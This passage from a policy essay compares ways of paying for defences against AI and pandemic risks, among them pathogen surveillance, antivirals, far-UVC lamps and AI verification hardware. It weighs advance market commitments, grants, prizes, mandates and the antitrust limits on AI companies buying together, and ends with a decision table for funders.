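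Charities fund much of the current development work through grants. The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million to cut the time from sample to result from 14 days to three, according to SecureBio's *Building a Three-Day Early Warning*. SecureBio says protecting a whole country would need far more money. Blueprint Biosecurity's call for proposals, *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, offers up to $5 million in total for better methods and names Britain's mSCAPE among the programmes they could help. SecureBio contributed to the call and may supply reviewers, although Blueprint excludes reviewers from cases where they have a conflict of interest. Because there are so few experts, a funder may struggle to find a tester who is not also a supplier.

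Some potential buyers doubt that the technology is ready. JPEO-CBRND, the US defence office that develops equipment against biological and chemical threats, said in undated guidance that untargeted sequencing was "not ready for prime time yet" and could be too slow and expensive for routine use. SecureBio's best time of seven days supports that view. Grants to make the technology faster are probably a better use of money now than a large subscription, although a small subscription would show suppliers that there is a customer.

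### Antivirals for an unknown virus

The Institute for Progress calls on BARDA, the US agency that pays for medical defences against pandemics and biological attacks, to offer advance purchase commitments for broad-spectrum antivirals, which work against many viruses. The institute does not suggest a price, quantity or specification.

The specification would be the hardest part. A trial can show that a drug works against this winter's influenza, but not that it will work against a virus that doesn't exist yet. BARDA could choose ten viruses from different families, publish five of the names and test the drug in animals against all ten. BARDA would also need a large safety trial, because doctors might give the drug to healthy people exposed in an outbreak. A drug that passed might still fail against the next pandemic virus, whereas the pneumococcal vaccine targeted a disease that doctors already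 understood.

The government would also be buying a stockpile. If it wanted 20 million courses and each had a shelf life of five years, it would have to replace four million a year, which would give the manufacturer steady sales. A drug that also worked against seasonal influenza would have ordinary customers and need a smaller subsidy.

### Cleaner air

Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps are a closer fit for a classic AMC. They use short-wavelength ultraviolet light to kill or disable airborne microbes, and appear safer for skin and eyes than older germicidal lamps. The product has an obvious unit, many possible buyers and properties that a laboratory can measure, such as how fast it clears microbes from a test chamber, how much ozone it makes and how long it lasts.

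Suppose a lamp costs $1,000 and schools will pay $400. A $300 million fund could add $600 to each of the first 500,000 sales if the seller promised to keep selling at $400 afterwards. However, a head teacher can't see whether a lamp is working, so the school's own payment would do little to keep out faulty lamps. The funder would have to rely on certification and spot checks.

Far-UVC lamps have done well in the laboratory, but those results don't show how many infections they prevent in a real classroom. The Institute for Progress wants the US health department to pay for large trials of far-UVC and of glycol vapours, another way of cleaning air, and to recommend changes to the American engineering standard for controlling airborne infection. It also wants Congress to give building owners incentives to buy the equipment. Trials should come before any large purchase commitment, since a fund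 that subsidised 500,000 lamps without them might prevent few infections, even if the lamps work well in test chambers.

### Budgets between outbreaks

Governments tend to cut spending on preparedness once an outbreak is over. The Harvard Gazette's *Stopping the next pandemic* describes a disease surveillance network that had proven successful but faced an "existential cliff" in its funding until it received $100 million. The Wisconsin testing programme also depends on continued financial support.

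The risk of budget cuts is a bigger problem for surveillance than for the other products. Stockpiled antivirals and installed lamps keep some of their value when funding ends, but a surveillance network stops working almost at once. Its staff leave, and it stops adding to its baseline data. A cancellation fee would compensate the supplier, but the public would still lose early warning of the next outbreak.

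Congress could reduce the risk by setting aside several years of money at the start. Five years of IFP's plan would cost $400 million, about a quarter of the pneumococcal fund. Some risk would remain, since the pneumococcal donors moved their unspent money to Covid-19 vaccines when those became more urgent.

A pathogen detection network may keep its funding more easily if it is useful every day. Local health departments would have a reason to defend a network that tracks influenza every winter and finds measles early. But they would prefer cheap tests for common viruses, so the contract would still need to include drills with unfamiliar ones to keep the service looking for new threats.

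## Buyers, binding promises and the choice between pull funding and grants

So far, most of the money for protection against AI comes from the companies that sell AI, and very little of it depends on results. The table shows the larger pledges with published amounts.

| Source | Pledge | Form | Share paid on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA and ARPA-H | About $24 million | Prizes in the AI Cyber Challenge | All |
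| British government | £18 million | Hardware security research | None |
| OpenAI Foundation | $17.2 million | Grant to SecureBio | None |
| Anthropic | $104 million | Model credits and donations | None |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access, training and support | None |
| Nvidia | $250 million | Computing for British AI safety laboratories | None reported |

These pledges total about $1.4 billion, of which less than 2% was for paying for results. This is a generous estimate of the companies' contributions, because they mostly give their own products and choose how to value them. Without those products, about $70 million remains, a third of which was for results and went to a single contest that is now over.

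In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation made the largest pledge, $25 billion for health and AI resilience together. The table omits it because the foundation didn't say how much each would get. If the foundation put 1% of the pledge into purchase commitments, the fund would be $250 million, about three times as large as the $80 million fund in the earlier device example.

### Who could buy

Governments are the most natural buyers of defensive products, because they can use some themselves and their citizens benefit from the rest. But the agencies that understand the technology are small. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI, the American AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year, and a single $80 million fund would use up nearly all of that.

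A foundation can wait years for a result without asking a legislature for money. But it doesn't use the devices itself, so it needs a partner that uses them and will refuse bad ones, as health ministries could refuse a bad vaccine.

Insurers have published no pledge comparable to those in the table, but they can change what their customers buy. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point out that cyber insurers already charge less to companies with good security and turn away some with bad security. Suppose a tamper-proof enclosure cuts a company's insured losses by an average of $200,000 a year. The insurer can offer a discount of up to $200,000, and the company will buy the enclosure if it costs less than the discount. If the enclosure also spares other people $10 million of expected harm, the discount will not reflect that benefit unless the law makes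 the company liable for the harm.

Insurers also have trouble pricing AI risk. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that many companies build on the same few models, so one fault could cause many claims at once. For now, insurers are more likely to reward a product that already has a good record than to create a market for a new one.

### Making the promise believable

In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the safety of very advanced AI. According to Arbel, the team ended up with 1–2%. No contract required OpenAI to provide the rest, and a supplier that had planned around the pledge would have had no legal claim.

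This kind of doubt raises costs even for a funder that always meant to pay. In the device example, an $80 million fund is just enough to interest a firm with a one-in-four chance of success. If the firm thinks there is a 30% chance that the funder will back out, the fund has to grow by 43%, to about $114 million.

A signed contract removes some of the firm's doubt about whether the buyer will pay, because the firm can sue, and setting the money aside removes more. For the pneumococcal vaccine, the World Bank agreed to cover any shortfall from its own funds if a donor paid late or not at all. The firm also needs an outside judge, above all when one party plays several roles, as in Britain, where the state is buying AI chips while it owns shares in possible bidders.

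OscarD thought that donors whose AI shares are growing fast lose little by waiting to pay, which is one of the better arguments for pull funding. But this works only if they keep the shares instead of putting cash in escrow (held by a third party until the conditions are met), and a donor who keeps the shares can change its mind. One compromise is to put the shares themselves in escrow. Shares worth $160 million would cover an $80 million promise even if their price halved, and the donor would get back whatever the firm didn't earn.

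The Antideficiency Act also bars American officials from committing money that Congress has not yet appropriated, unless another law allows it. Civilian agencies can generally sign multi-year contracts for up to five years, but they need the money for the first year and for the cost of cancelling. A promise to buy a device in seven years is therefore worth little unless Congress acts first.

In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for Project BioShield, a ten-year programme to buy medical defences against biological and other attacks, and let the health department contract for products up to eight years from approval. The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company that would be paid when it delivered an anthrax vaccine. VaxGen ran into trouble with its trials, missed a deadline, and lost the contract in December 2006 without delivering any vaccine.

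The buyer's funding was as credible as it could be, but the programme failed because the supplier was too weak to complete it. A law signed that month created BARDA to pay for development and allowed part of a contract's value to be paid at milestones. Anyone planning a purchase fund for small AI hardware firms should probably start from this revised model.

Prizes are easier. Under the main American prize law, an agency can't announce a contest until Congress has appropriated the prize money or a private funder has committed it in writing.

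### Buying together after the White House accord

AI companies are possible customers for tools that let them check on each other. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its terms: internal controls, an internal team to test them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the other three. The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the approach as telling the companies to police themselves.

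None of the reported terms commits anyone to buying anything. The auditors may want better tools, and participants could use the regular meetings to agree on a target specification. But the heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended without signing, so a buyers' group of signatories would leave out Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest owners of data centres.

A joint purchase would also have to comply with the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, without examining their effects, and weigh the benefits and harms of others. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a deal to slow down AI development could count as a restriction of output, which courts treat like price fixing. A court would view a deal to invest jointly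 in safety research very differently if each company still set its own development schedule.

Safety is a poor antitrust defence for the stricter kind of agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. A joint order for verification devices would be easier to defend on the ground that it helps competition by bringing to market a product that no company would order alone.

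The joint order would start to look like a slowdown if the companies promised each other not to release a model until the device was installed. If they used their combined weight to force down the price, they would be acting as a buyers' cartel and creating the hold-up problem for the supplier. An AMC with a fixed price that covers development costs avoids this price problem. Frontier's buyers have less to worry about because most of them, such as a clothing chain and a payments company, are not rivals.

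There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The DOJ and FTC withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. The old guidelines would not have helped much, because their safe zone covered only groups with no more than 20% of the affected market. The leading AI companies together would make up most of the market for a device that checks AI training.

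AI companies have gone well beyond asking for guidance. They approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was friendlier and offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. He pointed to a 2014 statement that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

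In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the outside lawyers and economists consulted opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A buyers' group could do this by writing a specification that only its favourite supplier can meet.

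A letter protects companies only from legal action by the department that wrote it. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on pacing, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow down. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), the subscribers cite the executives' public statements among their evidence. California's own ban on abusing buying power will also take effect in 2027.

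The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces the risk from private antitrust lawsuits. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and if the group notifies the government, it limits damages to actual losses rather than triple that amount. The Act was written for joint research, testing and production, so an order for finished products from an outside supplier may not qualify. It therefore offers a group of AI companies more protection for push funding than for pull funding.

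The safest arrangement is probably for an independent charity to write the specification and sign the contracts. Each company would decide separately how much to give, and outsiders could buy the product at the same price. The charity would ask for a business review letter before signing anything.

### Contracts that take years

The pneumococcal programme took about three years to go from the donors' pledge to the first supply contracts. The Institute for Progress cites evidence that the length of software task AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles about every seven months. At that rate it grows about 35-fold in three years. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, estimated that the doubling time is closer to four months, which would mean an increase of about 500-fold. Neither trend is reliable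 over that long a period, but a specification written at the start would clearly be out of date by the time the contracts were signed.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may get stuck with measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Pull funding makes one kind of early mistake cheap, because the funder pays little if nobody meets the target. The funder still pays the full price if somebody meets a target that turns out to be useless.

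*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between stronger AI, safety research and customers during an 18-month burst of progress. Safety research does more good early on because its discoveries reduce every later risk. Committing a fixed share to safety before knowing how well the research works loses little in the model, unless that research also makes AI more capable. The results depend on assumed risk levels, and Gan studies a regulator dividing up computing power, not a purchase fund. But a process as slow as the pneumococcal one would deliver nothing in Gan's scenario, because the 18 months would be over before anyone signed a contract.

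AI may also make the research cheaper. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. The experiment covered only one problem, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

If costs do fall quickly, a fixed reward encourages firms to wait. At an $80 million reward, the firm in the device example breaks even if it starts now. If AI tools will halve its research costs within a year, it can expect to make $10 million by starting then. A rival might get there first, but that risk is small in a field with few firms. The funder could remove the gain from waiting by cutting the reward to $40 million after a year, but it would have to guess how fast costs will fall. If there are enough bidders, it could avoid guessing by holding an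 auction every six months, in which firms bid for the smallest subsidy they will accept. Some drug companies suggested an offer for vaccines that rises until somebody accepts, but this would give firms more reason to wait.

This problem mostly affects software, because AI can't do much to speed up a year of ageing tests on a sealed enclosure or the construction of a factory. For software, the funder can agree the general terms once, including who the judge is, how payment works and how disputes are handled, and then add a short contract for each product. Most of the three years would go into the general agreement, and later contracts might take weeks.

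### When grants are the better buy

Suppose a funder can either grant $20 million to a team it chooses or offer a reward that any firm can try to win. Investors who want a 15% annual return and wait five years need, on average, about $40 million back for each $20 million attempt. If the funder's own money grows at 4% a year, that payment costs it about $33 million in today's money, or 1.65 times as much as the grant.

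The reward is a better choice than grants only if the firms it attracts are at least 1.65 times as likely to succeed as the teams the funder would have picked. If those teams would succeed 15% of the time, the firms have to succeed about 25% of the time. But for a donor whose investments grow at 15% a year, the reward and grants cost the same, and at higher growth rates the reward is cheaper. The calculation favors grants by assuming that a team with a grant works as hard as a firm that has risked its own money.

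In AI verification, this favours grants. The field is so small that a competent funder could meet every team in a month, and would probably choose among them about as well as the market. An $80 million reward might just raise the engineers' salaries. Supporters of pull funding can reply that the field is small because nobody pays for it, and that the best team may be working on something else. This is a good reason to offer a modest prize alongside the grants, but a prize doesn't help a newcomer who can't pay for the work upfront. A bank will lend against a signed order for a product that already works, but is much less likely to do so against a one-in-four chance of a prize.

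A dedicated research organisation, such as the non-profit that Ammann and Dalrymple suggested for tamper-proof AI chips, has the same advantage as a grant and can keep a team together for years. But it can continue even if nobody outside it wants the result. The Institute for Progress also wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to run verification programmes. These could close failing projects more easily than a non-profit would close itself.

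Combining a grant with a reward can keep most of the benefits. If a grant covers $15 million of the firm's $20 million, the reward can shrink from $80 million to $20 million, before accounting for the cost of waiting. Including that cost, the funder spends about $23 million in today's money instead of $33 million. The firm still loses $5 million of its own money if it fails, so it has a reason not to exaggerate its chances.

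### When a mandate is the better buy

A law that requires a product creates customers without a fund, and the companies that cause the risk pay for the product. Such a law works best when the product already exists. Volvo fitted three-point seat belts as standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new American cars. Arbel objects to AI mandates because there isn't yet an equivalent of the three-point seat belt to require. The Chip Security Act's first requirements avoid this problem by covering only techniques that are already feasible.

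Mandates sometimes force an invention. In 1970 Congress ordered car makers to cut certain exhaust emissions by 90% within about five years, which no car could do at the time. The industry got more time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The rule applied to a few rich companies that had to sell cars in the United States, and a laboratory could measure the exhaust. A rule that obliged AI companies to resist theft by a foreign intelligence service would also apply to a few rich companies, but there would be no comparable way to measure compliance.

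A national law also applies only within that country's borders. Arbel suggests a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate, because a subsidy to buyers gives foreign sellers an incentive too. American incentives for energy efficiency led Korean appliance manufacturers and Japanese car makers to redesign their products. However, the certificate needs the same kind of target as an AMC, and Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise simply because models get more capable. A credit based on such a test would subsidise the most capable models.

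Arbel also recommends awards and public rankings, which cost almost nothing. His evidence includes a workplace safety scheme whose members have injury rates about half their industry's average. Companies that are already safe are more likely to join, so the difference doesn't show how much the scheme reduces injuries. Arbel thinks prestige can't be gamed, but AI benchmarks are largely a contest for prestige, and they have had plenty of trouble with gaming.

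### Products that also help attackers

A tool that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it. Cheaper computing, or better ways of steering a model, can make AI more capable as well as safer. Subsidies for such work can advance capability even if companies divert none of the money. Arbel doubts that they would bother to divert modest safety subsidies into ordinary development, since they already spend so much on it. Under Gan's exception, a long commitment made in ignorance becomes much more expensive when safety work also advances capability. Commitments for such products should therefore be short.

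Payment terms can help favor defensive uses over offensive ones. A funder that pays for accepted patches rather than discovered flaws gives firms no reason to collect flaws they don't fix. A top-up limited to sales to hospitals and water companies doesn't subsidize sales to attackers, although it can't stop a copy from leaking. Products whose main output is dangerous knowledge, such as a list of the viruses that a detection system misses, are harder to handle. An open prize with a duty to publish is unsuitable for them, and a closed contract with vetted staff is better.

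Somebody still has to decide what is eligible. AI companies know the technology best, but they would be ruling on their own products and their competitors'. Government officials know the threats, but some work for agencies that use software flaws for spying, and those agencies shouldn't decide alone whether to fund a tool that removes the flaws. An independent committee could hear from both groups in private. So few people know these fields that the committee would have to include some with conflicts of interest, who could advise but not vote.

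The committee should decide whether a product is eligible before the firm starts its research. If there were a 10% chance that the committee would exclude the finished product, the $80 million fund would have to grow to about $89 million to offer the same expected reward. The committee will sometimes have to reverse its decision, because a harmless product can become dangerous as models improve. The contract should then guarantee the firm what it would have earned, or firms will build the risk of a reversal into their price.

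### A decision rule

The funder can work down the table and stop at the first row that fits.

| Fact about the product | Choice |
|---|---|
| It would help attackers at least as much as defenders | No open reward; at most a closed contract |
| Nobody can write a test that a cheat would fail | Grants, including one to develop the test |
| Customers already pay what it costs | No subsidy, except for customers too poor to buy |
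| It exists, large companies could add it, and an inspector could check | A mandate |
| It exists, but nobody will build the factory without a guaranteed price | An AMC or offtake agreement |
| It needs research, and the funder knows nearly all the capable teams | Grants, with a small reward for success |
| It needs research, and capable teams may be anywhere | A prize or AMC, with milestone payments for small firms |

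If demand depends on a treaty or an outbreak, the funder should add a readiness fee to whichever option it chooses. For software, the funder should prefer contracts of a year or less.

A product can move to a different row of the table, so the funder should review the table at least once a year. For example, a meter that detects disguised AI training should be funded with grants today, because nobody has a fair test for it yet. Once a fair test exists, the funder could order a few hundred meters at a fixed price. If governments then agree to limit training, they can require the meter, which the order will have made available.
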